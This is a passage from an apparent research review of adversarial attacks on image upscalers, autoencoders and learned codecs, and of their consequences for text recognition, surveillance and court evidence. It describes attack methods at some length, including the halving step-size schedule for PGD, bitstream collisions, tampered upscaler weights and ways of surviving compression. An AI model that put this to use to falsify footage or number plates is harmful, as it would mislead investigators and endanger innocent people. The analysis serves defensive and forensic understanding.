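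SIAGT's perturbations transferred only moderately. At fourfold enlargement, direct attacks on five networks of this type gave 12 to 17 dB, while perturbations made for one network and fed to another gave 22 to 27 dB. The second term of the loss, meant to improve transfer, did so consistently but by no more than 0.6 dB. Two methods that help perturbations transfer between classifiers did worse. Attacks using one of them hardly damaged even the network they were computed on.

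In the second half of the paper's survey, 60 people compared enlargements of the clean and altered images. They preferred the clean one in 84 per cent of cases and the attacked one in 12 per cent, and could not decide in the rest. Because they judged quality, their answers confirm that the damage is visible but don't show whether anyone misread the picture. The paper's tests with text and face recognition programs come closer to measuring that. Damage alone is enough for one use the paper proposes, in which a publisher perturbs free low-resolution previews so that nobody can upscale them into usable copies.

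### Attacks through a reference photograph

*RefSR-Adv* alters only the reference photograph from which some upscalers copy texture, and leaves the LR input unchanged. Checking the LR file against a stored fingerprint would therefore not detect the attack. The attack used a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps on four upscalers. The PSNR values below, for the CUFED5 test set, compare the output with the true photograph rather than the normal output, so they include the upscaler's ordinary errors.

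| Upscaler | Use of the reference | Normal PSNR (dB) | Attacked PSNR (dB) | Loss (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | shrinks it | 25.40 | 21.84 | 3.56 |
| MASA-SR | shrinks it | 24.65 | 19.69 | 4.96 |
| SSMTF | full resolution | 28.13 | 18.88 | 9.25 |
| DATSR | full resolution | 27.76 | 17.12 | 10.64 |

The two upscalers that perform best on clean photographs perform worst under attack. *RefSR-Adv* attributes this to their use of the reference at full resolution, since shrinking it blurs away much of a fine perturbation. None of the four upscalers lost more than 0.2 dB to random noise of the same strength. The attack worked better when the reference closely resembled the scene. DATSR lost less, 8.63 dB, with the least similar references because it copied less from them.

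GAN training made less difference here than between ESRGAN and RRDB. Versions of TTSR, MASA-SR and DATSR trained on pixel error alone lost less than the full versions, though for DATSR the difference was only half a decibel. For SSMTF, the pixel-error version lost slightly more than the full version on all three test sets. The paper attributes this to SSMTF's architecture, a state space model that processes an image as one long sequence and could spread small errors through all of it, but no experiment isolates that cause.

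The reference photograph is far larger than the LR input, so a targeted attacker can adjust many more values and the shortage of input pixels matters less. But the LR input still fixed the overall shapes in the attacked pictures, and only the texture broke down. An attacker who alters the reference might therefore be able to change the lettering on a distant sign, but probably not the sign's outline. *RefSR-Adv* does not test this.

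### Transformers and diffusion models

The oldest and most detailed measurements come from convolutional networks, so they describe older upscalers better than current ones. Transformers don't appear to be safer. Some studies of image classifiers had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* tested whether this holds for restoration. It attacked Restormer, a transformer, and two simplified versions of it, and found all three highly vulnerable. Under attack, Restormer produced false ripples along edges, while one of the simplified networks produced grids and wrong colours. These networks were removing blur, not enlarging images, but the results for DRCT and DATSR also suggest that transformers are no safer. However, TTSR, also a transformer, lost only a third as many decibels as DATSR, so the type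 of network alone is a poor predictor of vulnerability.

There is much less evidence on diffusion upscalers. *RefSR-Adv* excludes them because they generate images by random sampling. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one, ResShift, to clean images that have been altered to fool a classifier. Its program smooths each image, enlarges it with ResShift and resizes the result for the classifier. The paper uses a diffusion upscaler because other upscalers can carry the effects of the perturbation into the enlarged image. But those perturbations were aimed at the classifier, and perturbations usually transfer less well between classifiers and networks that produce images. ResShift's success at cleaning them is therefore only weak evidence that it would withstand an attack designed for it.

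Measuring such an attack would also require a control for ordinary variation between runs, which could account for a change in the output. If two normal runs differ by 15 levels and an attacked run differs from a normal one by 16, the attack has had almost no effect. Using the same random numbers for both runs removes this variation, but the perturbation may then work only with those numbers. The experimenter would have to compute it over many random draws and test it on new ones.

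## The same attack on autoencoders and learned image codecs

No published attack on an upscaler's input appears to have tried to replace the whole picture with an unrelated one. Researchers have tried this on autoencoders and learned image codecs, which are also networks that take in an image and return one. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent representation, and rebuilds the image from that list. A learned image codec is a compression program that does the same, but also rounds the numbers and packs them into a small file.

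Users expect the output of an autoencoder or learned codec to show the same thing as the input, as they do with an upscaler. But the output is no larger than the input, so a perfect autoencoder or codec would copy the picture.

### Digits and faces

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, first tried to pull an autoencoder's output directly toward a target image, which only blurred the output. They then attacked the latent representation instead:

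minimise Δ(z(x + δ), z(t)) + C · ‖δ‖

Here z(x + δ) and z(t) are the latent representations of the altered image and the target, and Δ measures how different they are. The perturbation has no fixed size limit, but the constant C controls how heavily it is penalized, and a larger C keeps the altered image closer to the original. In a variational autoencoder, the paper's main focus, the encoder gives each latent number a mean and a spread, so Δ compares probability distributions.

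Tabacof and colleagues attacked 25 random pairs of images from MNIST and from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 100 values of C for each pair. Perturbations small enough to fool a classifier left the output almost unchanged. As the perturbation grew, the output approached the target roughly in proportion, without the sudden flip they had hoped for. The raw scores of classifiers also changed in proportion to the perturbation. Classifiers seem to flip suddenly because their last step converts those scores into probabilities, a step that networks that return images usually don't have.

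*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how an attacker might use this. Two people save bandwidth by sending each other only latent representations. The attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder reconstructs it as a request for money.

They compared three losses on an autoencoder with GAN training. One raised a classifier's score for the chosen class, another matched the output to the network's own reconstruction of a target image, and the third matched the latent representations. With the classifier loss, every MNIST digit altered to become a 4 fooled the classifier, but none of the outputs was recognisable as a 4, and most looked like a 5. Classifier scores are weak evidence in the experiments on upscaled faces for the same reason.

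On MNIST the other two losses worked about equally well. On house numbers, about 85 of 100 outputs were convincing zeros when the attack matched the latent representations, but only about 5 were when it matched the output. The comparison is not quite even, because the perturbations in the latent attack were about a fifth larger. Of the first 12 altered house numbers, two already looked like zeros before the network processed them, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero, so some of the attacks succeeded by visibly changing the input into a zero.

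The latent attack's success depended heavily on the target. By an automatic count, it turned 90 to 99 per cent of the other house numbers into a 5, depending on the original digit, but only 5 to 14 per cent into an 8. Each target was a single randomly chosen image, so the difference may be due more to those two images than to the digits.

Kos and colleagues also attacked images of faces, 64 pixels wide, to make the model output a different face. Most outputs closely resembled the target face. In this experiment, optimizing the input to match the target's output worked better than matching its latent representation. The typical change to the input was about 21 grey levels out of 255, assuming the paper's pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the changes were not subtle.

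In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) succeeded with the attack on the output that had failed two years earlier. They plotted the remaining distance to the target against the size of the perturbation and used the area under the curve as a resistance score, where 100 means that the attack made no progress. Averaged over all their networks and images, the score was 46 for attacks on the latent representation and 33 for attacks on the output. The most resistant network, a version of DRAW that builds up its picture in 16 steps, would have seemed nearly immune if tested only with the latent attack, against which it scored 95, but it scored only 47 against the output attack.

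### Number plates and identical files

Learned codecs handle full-sized photographs and are moving into practical use. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) describes standards work on them, including JPEG AI. A codec standard has to be public for files to open everywhere, so an attacker can plausibly have the weights. However, most research on attacking codecs covers untargeted attacks, and Lu and colleagues describe the attackers' goals as a distorted picture, a larger file or both.

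Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, also mainly measured distortion, but they tried targeted attacks in an appendix. When the perturbation exceeds a threshold, their attack shrinks it; otherwise, the attack moves the output toward the codec's reconstruction of the target. On handwritten digits from MNIST, the attack made the output look more like the chosen digit than the original one.

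Chen and Ma considered this loss hard to apply to large photographs with many objects, and suggested attacking only the part that people look at, such as text or a face. In street scenes, they changed the numbers on number plates. The loss gave the area outside the plate a tenth of the weight, which let the attack use some of the surrounding pixels. In their example, this worked better than perturbing the plate alone. As with the altered score card, they show only selected pictures and give no success rate.

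*Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (Madden, Dorje and Li, 2025) showed that one image can be altered to compress to exactly the same file as a completely different target image, so the decoder returns the same output for both. With images 256 pixels wide, the attack worked every time on two simple codecs at the three lowest quality settings. On a more advanced codec, it worked for 5 to 33 per cent of images at the lowest setting. It never worked on any of the three codecs at setting 5 or above. Lower settings discard more information, so more images share the same file.

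This attack did not limit the size of the perturbation. On faces at the lowest setting, the altered image was typically 0.62 units from its source, a large change, and 0.88 units from the target. When Madden and colleagues applied the gradient to every pixel, the altered image turned into the target. They avoided this by changing only one row of pixels in three. An ordinary gradient attack with a fixed limit on the perturbation produced no matches.

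### Why the usual attack stalls on a whole photograph

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, tried to replace entire photographs of 768 by 512 pixels while keeping the change to each input pixel within a budget. They first used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM with a random starting perturbation. It failed, although it is among the strongest attacks on classifiers.

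They trace the failure to the codec's tendency to copy its input. Suppose a pixel has the value 200 in the source and 60 in the target, and the budget is 20 levels. Lowering the input pixel by one level lowers the corresponding output pixel by about one level and barely affects the others. An attack that follows the gradient therefore darkens the pixel until it reaches 180, the lowest value the budget allows. The output is then also about 180, still far from 60.

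When this happens at every pixel, the perturbation becomes the clipped difference between the target and the source, which an attacker can compute without gradients. Liang and colleagues call the result a "lazy example". Both this image and the codec's output look like the source with a faint watermark of the target.

They divide the possible inputs into two regions. In the wide identity region, the codec returns nearly what it receives, so a small perturbation can change the output only slightly. A successful attack must therefore use an input in the narrow amplification region, where the codec greatly enlarges some perturbations. Ordinary photographs mostly lie outside this region.

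A successful search goes through three stages. In the first, "lazying", it moves quickly to the clipped difference. In the second, "oscillating", it moves back and forth near that point, and whether it happens to enter the amplification region depends partly on the random start. In the third, "refining", it searches that region for a perturbation that the codec enlarges into the target.

To follow the stages, Liang and colleagues measured how closely the perturbation's direction matched the clipped difference, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They tested one pair of photographs on a codec called LALIC, with a budget of 0.08, or about 20 grey levels. With a step size of 2.55 levels, the similarity reached 0.82 after 17 steps and was still 0.78 after 93, then fell to 0.27 by step 300 and 0.21 by step 500. The search had entered the amplification region, but its steps were too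 large to settle on a good perturbation there, and the output was poor. With half that step size, the similarity was still 0.74 at the end, so the search never properly left the clipped difference.

### Large steps first, small steps later

The remedy is to start with large steps and make them smaller. Liang and colleagues halve the step size after each fifth of the run. With *s₀* for the first step size and *T* for the number of steps, the size at step *t* is

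sₜ = s₀ · (1/2)^⌊5t/T⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. In a run of 500 steps, the attack takes 100 steps of 2.55 levels, 100 of about 1.28, and so on down to 0.16. Nothing else about PGD changes. Similar schedules also improve attacks on classifiers, but those attacks usually work without one.

The tests used the 24 photographs of the Kodak collection. Two served as targets, one for each orientation, and the other 22 as sources. The codecs LALIC, DCAE and CCA date from 2024 and 2025, and HiFi-VRIC from 2022. The table gives the PSNR between the attacked output and the target. The first two results probably use the default budget of about 20 levels, and the last uses a budget of 0.10, or about 25 levels.

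| Codec | Steps | Fixed step size (dB) | Halved step size (dB) | Halved, larger budget (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LALIC | 1,500 | 14.7 | 18.7 | 23.2 |
| DCAE | 40,000 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| CCA | 40,000 | 14.3 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 5,000 | 17.8 | 20.7 | 21.9 |

When the attack fails completely, the PSNR is about 12 dB, which means a typical error of 64 levels. In the best results, the typical error is 18 levels for LALIC and 31 for CCA. The outputs' similarity to the target, measured with CLIP, a network that compares what two pictures show, was 0.68 to 0.84 with the larger budget and 0.52 to 0.58 for failed attacks. The attack therefore imposes the target's main content, but the copies are rough. Gandikota and colleagues' attack on a deblurring network reached 26.8 dB with a budget of only 4 levels, though on faces rather than varied photographs.

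Liang and colleagues give no success rate and did not ask people what they saw. They used only two target pictures, so it is hard to know how much the results depend on the target. They also do not report whether the effect remains after rounding the altered image to whole grey levels, which could matter because the last steps are much smaller than one level.

The attack takes a lot of computation. Untargeted attacks on codecs usually need tens to hundreds of steps, while replacing one picture with another mostly took thousands. Liang and colleagues compare the computation for a single image to that of training a small network. On DCAE, extra steps hardly helped when the allowed perturbation was too small.

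With the 20-level budget, the attack also increased the compressed file size about 6 times for CCA, 9 times for DCAE and 24 times for LALIC. HiFi-VRIC did not finish encoding the altered images within five minutes. The larger files might be a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to send the victim the false picture over an ordinary connection.

### How much applies to upscalers

The first stage should look much the same on an upscaler. The simplest upscaler copies each input pixel into a block of sixteen, so the gradient for an input pixel is the sum of sixteen differences between the output and the target. This sum equals sixteen times the difference between the input pixel and the average of the target's block. I-FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so the factor of sixteen has no effect, and the attack moves the perturbation directly toward the clipped difference between the shrunken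 target and the input. A real upscaler also roughly preserves its input at coarse scale, so the attack should move broad shapes toward the target in the same way.

An attack can probably change an upscaler's output more easily than a codec's. When Chen and Ma tried an untargeted I-FGSM attack on a common codec, its output changed about 2.5 to 2.8 times as much as its input. This ratio, the gain, was about 16 for the upscaler EDSR under the same method and a perturbation of similar size. Chen and Ma's stronger attack produced average gains of 3 to 11 across the codecs they tested. The test images differed, but the gap is large. However, upscalers amplify fine patterns far more than broad ones, so a high gain doesn't mean that the attack can replace a picture's main shapes.

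Steering the output toward a chosen image is harder with a fourfold upscaler than with a codec, because the upscaler has only one input value for every sixteen output values, while a codec has equal numbers of each. The autoencoders were easier still, because their latent codes were smaller than their inputs. Kos and colleagues' face network had 12,288 input values but only 2,048 latent numbers, so the attacker could adjust six values for every number that had to match. An upscaler such as ESRGAN has no comparable bottleneck to attack. A codec can also use more bits for a strange image, as the larger files show, while an upscaler's input has a fixed size.

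An upscaler gives the attacker more freedom over fine detail than a codec does. A codec's training penalises it for changing any visible detail, but an upscaler has to choose detail that the small image doesn't determine. An attacker may therefore be able to switch the output between two plausible digits or expressions without finding a narrow region of high gain far from ordinary inputs. This makes the codec results a better guide to attacks that replace a whole picture than to attacks that change a few strokes.

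They also make consistency look like a weaker limit on the attacker's choice of target, because researchers usually measure it on ordinary images. Codecs also reproduce ordinary images closely, yet LALIC's attacked outputs must have differed from their altered inputs by roughly 20 levels or more. An upscaler that is consistent on ordinary photographs may likewise be inconsistent on an attacked one, unless its design guarantees consistency for every input.

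The three-stage account also makes it unclear how Choi and colleagues altered the score card in only 50 steps of 0.32 levels each, since 500 steps of about 0.26 levels on LALIC never moved the perturbation away from the clipped difference. Either ESRGAN leaves its copying behaviour much more readily than a codec does, as its strong reaction to untargeted attacks suggests, or the clipped difference was enough to turn the 7 into a 9. Measuring how similar the perturbation is to the clipped difference, as Liang and colleagues did, would show which explanation is right.

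Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2026 method on an upscaler. Recent research on attacked upscalers has addressed other problems. *RefSR-Adv* maximises the error in the output, and *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) concerns upscalers whose weights an attacker has altered. Trying the halving schedule on ESRGAN would require little new code, and each step should take less computation than on Liang and colleagues' photographs because the inputs are small.

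## Consequences for text recognition and surveillance

An attacker can do harm without controlling what the upscaled image shows. Many systems send the upscaled image straight to a program that reads text or looks for faces, and damaging the image may be enough to make that program fail. Researchers have tested this on far more images than they could show to human viewers. Most of their tests measure how often the program stops giving the right answer, which is a poor guide to how often an attacker could make it give a particular wrong answer.

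### Reading text and finding faces after an attack

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* includes tests of its untargeted attack, SIAGT, on three recognition tasks. The text came from TextZoom, a set of 4,373 small photographs of writing in real scenes, sorted by difficulty. The house numbers came from SVHN and the faces from WIDER FACE, whose images the researchers shrank by a factor of four. The table gives the percentage the recognition program got right from the small image, its normal enlargement and the attacked enlargement.

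| Task | Small image | Enlarged | Enlarged after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 58.6 | 60.0 | 28.1 |
| Text, medium | 36.6 | 37.6 | 24.7 |
| Text, hard | 29.3 | 29.3 | 26.2 |
| Text, average | 42.5 | 43.4 | 26.4 |
| House numbers | 54.25 | 55.15 | 25.02 |
| Face detection, average | 56.27 | 77.00 | 19.99 |

After the attack, every average was far below the score for the clean small images, so an operator would have done better without the upscaler. When there was no attack, enlargement raised accuracy on text and house numbers by only 0.9 percentage points, so skipping it would have made little difference. But it added 20.7 points for face detection, which gives an operator a good reason to use the upscaler there and accept the risk.

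The attack cut text-recognition accuracy by more than half on the easy images but only by about a tenth on the hard ones, which are closer to what a distant security camera records. The recognition program failed on most of the hard images even without the attack, and the letters it could still read may have been large, soft shapes that a fine perturbation disturbs less.

SIAGT garbled these images without planting any chosen text. In the accuracy figures, a misread number and an unreadable one count as the same failure. If the attack had replaced one digit with another at random, it would have produced the digit an attacker wanted one time in nine. A number plate of six letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possibilities, so a random error would almost never produce the chosen plate.

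The face figures concern detection, which locates a face without identifying the person. A missed face helps someone who wants to avoid notice, but it can't incriminate anyone else.

The paper also does not give the recognition programs' scores on the attacked small images, so the perturbation could have caused some of the loss by disrupting those programs directly. The upscaler probably caused most of it, since LIIF strongly amplifies such perturbations. The ambiguity is greater in *Can Adversarial Modifications Undermine Super-resolution Algorithms?* (Lunga and Sreehari, 2025). Lunga and Sreehari found 20 per cent lower accuracy for text classification and 30 per cent lower accuracy for face recognition after attacks, but they aimed the face attack at the recognition network itself.

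### Steering the program behind the upscaler

An attacker who knows which program will examine the enlarged image can include that program when computing the attack. Ohayon and colleagues did this by placing a gender classifier after GFPGAN, but the idea is older. *When deep fool meets deep prior* (Yin and colleagues, 2018) presents three attacks that act through an upscaler. One changes the style of the enlarged image, another misleads a classifier, and the third misleads a captioning program.

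These attacks leave the small image largely usable for its normal purposes, and the harm appears only after enlargement. If *C* is the classifier and *f* the upscaler, the attacker wants *C*(*f*(*x* + *δ*)) to be wrong while *C*(*x* + *δ*) stays right. Someone who checks the small image with the same classifier would see nothing unusual. A wrong caption could do more damage than a wrong label, because someone searching hours of footage may read only the captions.

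Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free*, object that Yin and colleagues' classification attack requires full knowledge of both the upscaler and the classifier. They wanted a method for people who post small photographs of themselves and don't want strangers to identify them by enlarging the photographs. These people can't know which upscaler a stranger will use.

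Their main method relies on the upscaler being accurate. The owner first perturbs the large photograph so that a classifier gets it wrong, then shrinks it by averaging blocks of pixels and posts the small version. A good upscaler reconstructs the large photograph closely enough to include the part of the perturbation that makes the classifier fail. This is the simplest attack on an upscaler, with the perturbed photograph as the target.

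Rajabi and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 celebrity photographs using Clarifai, a commercial face recognition service. With the upscaler CAR at a scale factor of 4, the service recognised 86.16 per cent of the ordinary enlargements and 0.5 per cent of the perturbed ones. Results were similar with three other upscalers, where it recognised at most 1.66 per cent of the perturbed faces. The service still detected a face in more than 99 per cent of the perturbed images, so the attack, unlike SIAGT, hid people's identities but not their presence.

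The perturbation was visible, however, which the researchers accepted because the photograph's owner has no need to hide it. Some of the enlarged faces also no longer looked much like the originals. An attacker tampering with a security camera would have to make the changes harder to notice.

Another experiment used photographs of objects and a perturbation that is hard to see in the small image. To rule out ordinary failures, it included only photographs that the classifier, ResNet101, still labelled correctly after normal enlargement. With the perturbation limited to about 8 grey levels, ResNet101 mislabelled 58.7 per cent of the enlargements made from perturbed photographs. Adding the same perturbation directly to normal enlargements caused it to mislabel only 28.6 per cent. Upscaling therefore did not remove the perturbation's effect, and may have strengthened it.

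A second classifier, not used to compute the perturbation, mislabelled 56.6 per cent of the photographs, almost as many as the first. Some of these may be ordinary errors, because the researchers had screened the photographs with only the first classifier. Still, an attacker seems to need little knowledge of the victim's system to evade recognition, though making it name a particular other person would be harder.

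### Altering the upscaler instead of the image

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have focused on an attacker who can't alter the images. In *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models*, the attacker publishes a tampered upscaler and waits for someone to download it.

Three of the four attempts to train an upscaler to mislead a classifier failed. The first added a separate perturbation to each training photograph, computed to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. The upscaler couldn't learn when to add a perturbation or what kind to add, because each one depended on its own photograph. The second attempt used the same perturbation for every photograph. The upscaler learned to reproduce it, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 90 to 62 per cent across all classes, which a user would soon notice. The third changed the training loss to lower the classifier's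 score for a single class, but this also ruined its accuracy on the others.

The researchers wanted a classifier with 43 classes to mistake warplanes for trailer trucks. Their fourth attempt worked better because the loss rewarded correct labels for every other class. After the upscaler had been trained for five rounds, the classifier's accuracy on warplanes had fallen from 82 to 10 per cent, and it labelled 36 per cent of them as trailer trucks. Its accuracy over all classes was 84.6 per cent, close to the 87.3 per cent it reached on the original photographs. But the upscaler had visibly discoloured the planes. A later version produced subtler flaws and a weaker attack, in which the classifier labelled 36 per cent of the warplanes correctly and 28 per cent as trailer trucks.

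*The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* refined this method under the name AdvSR and reached much higher success rates, though with only five classes. Each rate was measured on 50 pictures of warplanes. SwinIR's rate was 80 per cent (40 pictures), with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 90 per cent. With five classes, the classifier still labelled at least 97 per cent of the other pictures correctly, so a user who tested the system on ordinary vehicles would have little reason to be suspicious.

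The experiments used only one pair of classes and tested each upscaler with the same classifier used to train it. They also didn't test whether the effect remains after a user trains the upscaler further on clean images, as many users do. An attacker may not know which classifier the victim uses, so success rates could be much lower in practice.

In surveillance, tampering with the upscaler and altering its input suit different aims. A tampered upscaler can hide a whole type of vehicle in the footage from every camera that feeds it, for as long as it stays in use. It can't easily change the number plate shown on one car on one evening, because the attacker fixes its behaviour beforehand. Altering the input could do this, at least in principle, but someone has to tamper with that evening's images.

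### What an attacker on surveillance footage would need

Typically, a camera compresses the video, a recorder stores it, and an investigator later exports a clip, picks a frame, crops it to a face or number plate, and runs the upscaler. The attacker has to change the file somewhere along this path.

To alter surveillance footage before it is upscaled, an outsider would have to break into the camera, the recorder or the network between them. People who supply the image themselves, such as a witness who hands over a phone video or a party to a lawsuit, can alter it much more easily because they have no security to defeat. *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* also lists public datasets and automated systems that fetch images from elsewhere, where the attacker likewise has no security to defeat.

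An attacker might also try to put the pattern in front of the camera, for example on a sticker beside the number plate. Kurakin and colleagues found that some perturbed pictures still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. Fooling an upscaler this way looks much harder, because the perturbation has to control individual pixels of a small, distant object, and the pattern lines up differently with those pixels whenever the car moves.

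The attacker also needs to know the upscaler, or have one similar enough for the perturbation to transfer. Untargeted perturbations transferred unevenly between upscalers, and producing a chosen digit on an unknown upscaler should be harder. Even knowing the model's name may not be enough. *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* points out that small differences in rounding or the resizing formula can greatly weaken an attack on the input, as can random changes before enlargement.

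Compression is probably the greatest obstacle for an attacker. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of waves. It then rounds the strength of each wave, most coarsely for the finest ones. Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard to a plain grey block, alternately raising and lowering pixels by 7 levels. At quality 50, with the standard table for brightness, JPEG removes the checkerboard completely, but it preserves a brightening of the whole block by only 4 levels. At quality 90, a checkerboard stronger than about 1.5 levels survives, so the attack's success depends heavily on the camera's settings. Video compression rounds fine waves away similarly.

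Resizing has much the same effect. If the investigator's software shifts the image by half a pixel and averages neighbours, raised and lowered pixels cancel exactly, while a broad change in brightness remains. Upscalers amplify fine patterns far more than broad ones, so the perturbations that work best in the laboratory are also the most likely to be lost before the image reaches the upscaler.

Cropping does less damage. In a convolutional upscaler, a crop that keeps the pixel values unchanged affects the output mainly near the new edges. Some transformers divide the image into a grid of windows starting from a corner, so a crop can shift that grid.

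An attacker can prepare for different crops, sizes and compression settings by computing the perturbation over many random combinations of them, so that it works on average. The perturbation then has to work under many more conditions than it did for Choi and colleagues' score card, within the same small size limit.

Computing time is less of a problem for stored footage. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. At SIAGT's 4 to 28 seconds per image, attacking all of them would take about 20 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes on one graphics card, which is far too slow for a live camera. The false detail should also match from frame to frame, because an investigator who enlarges two neighbouring frames and gets two different numbers will distrust both.

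### Editing the footage instead

Someone who can add an adversarial perturbation to the file can also edit the image directly. Pasting a different digit into the small image works whichever upscaler the investigator uses. The edit consists of broad strokes, so it survives compression and resizing much better than a fine perturbation. It also fools people who view the small image without enlarging it.

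An attack on the upscaler has an advantage when somebody will compare the stored original with what they remember or with another copy. The original still looks right, and the false detail appears only in the enlargement, so an investigator may blame the upscaler or suspect nothing. Someone who submits a video as evidence could let the other side examine the file and still benefit from the false enlargement.

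The attack's advantage over editing the small image directly is greatest when people would notice an edit but not a perturbation within the budget. If people can read the plate in the small image, they will notice that the enlargement shows a different one. If they can't, they would probably also miss a careful edit to the same few blurred pixels. A digital signature made in the camera would expose both changes, because it covers the file's exact contents rather than its appearance.

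A related attack does let the attacker choose the resulting picture, but it works on shrinking rather than enlargement. Many programs that shrink images compute each output pixel from only a few input pixels. *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* describes earlier research in which attackers changed only those few pixels. The large image looks almost normal, but the shrunken one shows the attacker's chosen picture. Pillow, a common image library, is harder to attack because it averages over a wider area the more it shrinks an image.

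The same report suggests that the principle extends to enlargement by fixed formulas, but this seems doubtful for attacks that plant content. A shrinking program can discard fifteen of every sixteen pixels, and with them the original picture, while an enlarging program uses every pixel. A surveillance system that shrinks its frames before analysing them may therefore be easier to feed a false picture than one that enlarges them.

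### Enhanced images in court and in police work

The best-known court ruling on upscaled video is *State of Washington v. Puloka*. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone, but the video was blurred. The defence hired a videographer to enlarge and sharpen it with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and asked the court to admit the result.

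According to Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the videographer at the hearing did not know what the program's developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI. Resch also reports that a certified forensic video analyst, testifying for the state, said the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16. That is a scale factor of 4, so the program had computed roughly fifteen of every sixteen pixels the jury would see. *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the analyst also said the program had altered shapes and colours.

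The court excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. Under the *Frye* standard, which Washington uses for new scientific methods, the side offering the evidence must show that the relevant experts generally accept the method. The defence pointed to the program's wide use in video production, but the court held that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts. These analysts had not reviewed the program and could not reproduce its results. The court also found that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened". The jury saw the original video instead and convicted Puloka in May 2024.

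The ruling removes much of what an attacker could gain at trial, although the case itself involved no attacker. The state's analyst contrasted Topaz with bicubic interpolation and other fixed formulas, which forensic analysts can document and repeat. Those formulas also barely amplify a perturbation. If a court accepts only such methods, an attacker can hardly steer the enlargements, but they will be no sharper than the recording allows.

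Publishing an upscaler's weights would help address the ruling's concern with secrecy, but it would let attackers as well as forensic analysts examine and test the model. A closed product is harder to attack directly but also harder for a court to trust. Open weights still seem the better choice for evidence, because an expert can repeat the enlargement and compare the result with those of other methods.

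*Puloka* is a trial court decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. When Resch wrote, no published decision in the United States had approved video enhanced by generative AI as trial evidence. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, says leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but thought courts might accept similar technology as it develops.

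Courts also see only part of what police do with images. Officers may publish an enlarged picture of a suspect or run it through a face recognition program long before a trial, without a judge first checking the method. In *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance*, Weston (2026) reports that the North Carolina office had posted an AI-altered picture online to identify people connected with a break-in at a motor speedway. The office took the picture down, and in September 2026 the sheriff announced that it would stop enhancing suspects' photographs with AI.

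A false face at this stage could produce tips about the wrong person and send officers after them, even if no jury ever saw it. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio then sued, alleging that the detective had relied on the match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case continue, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

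That case concerned face recognition, and the report mentions no upscaler or attack. It matters here because an attacker who falsifies one picture usually can't also falsify the bank's records or the suspect's alibi. Under the Florence police department's policy, according to the complaint, a match is only a lead. Where officers follow such a rule, a falsified face wastes their time and may bring an innocent person under suspicion, but it should not be enough for an arrest.

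### Wrong text without an attacker

Upscalers also produce false text without an attack. A diffusion upscaler has learned what letters look like, so it may turn a few blurred pixels into a sharp word that was not in the original scene. *TGSR* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) measures how often this happens and introduces a method to reduce it.

In one study, researchers degraded photographs that contained text, enlarged them with the diffusion upscaler PASD and cropped out 271,226 pieces of text. They had a large AI model read each piece and compared its reading with the true text. The two matched in 23.29 per cent of cases, and the researchers labelled the other 76.71 per cent as hallucinated. When they degraded the photographs in a way not used in PASD's training, the match rate fell to 14.03 per cent.

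The reading model could answer that a piece was unreadable, and that answer also counted as a mismatch. The 76.71 per cent therefore includes illegible smears as well as convincing false words and words with one wrong letter. Only the false words and one-letter errors are likely to mislead anyone.

A second test is more informative because it separates the words a program misreads from those it misses. Hu and colleagues used 847 pairs of small and large images taken with real cameras, and ran a text-reading program on the enlargements. They give its precision, the share of its readings that were right, and its recall, the share of the true words it found and read correctly. Together these show roughly how many right and wrong readings it produced for every 100 words in the scene:

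| Enlargement method | Right readings | Wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 22 | 10 |
| Real-ESRGAN (GAN-trained) | 30 | 21 |
| PiSA-SR (diffusion) | 41 | 34 |
| SUPIR (diffusion) | 37 | 45 |
| TeReDiff (diffusion, designed for text) | 42 | 37 |
| TeReDiff with TGSR | 42 | 17 |

The diffusion upscalers nearly doubled the number of words the program read correctly compared with bicubic interpolation, but they more than tripled the number it got wrong. An investigator looking for a few leads might accept that, but someone relying on a single number plate should not, because nearly half of the readings from TeReDiff's enlargements were wrong. On the smallest quarter of the text, only 15 per cent were right.

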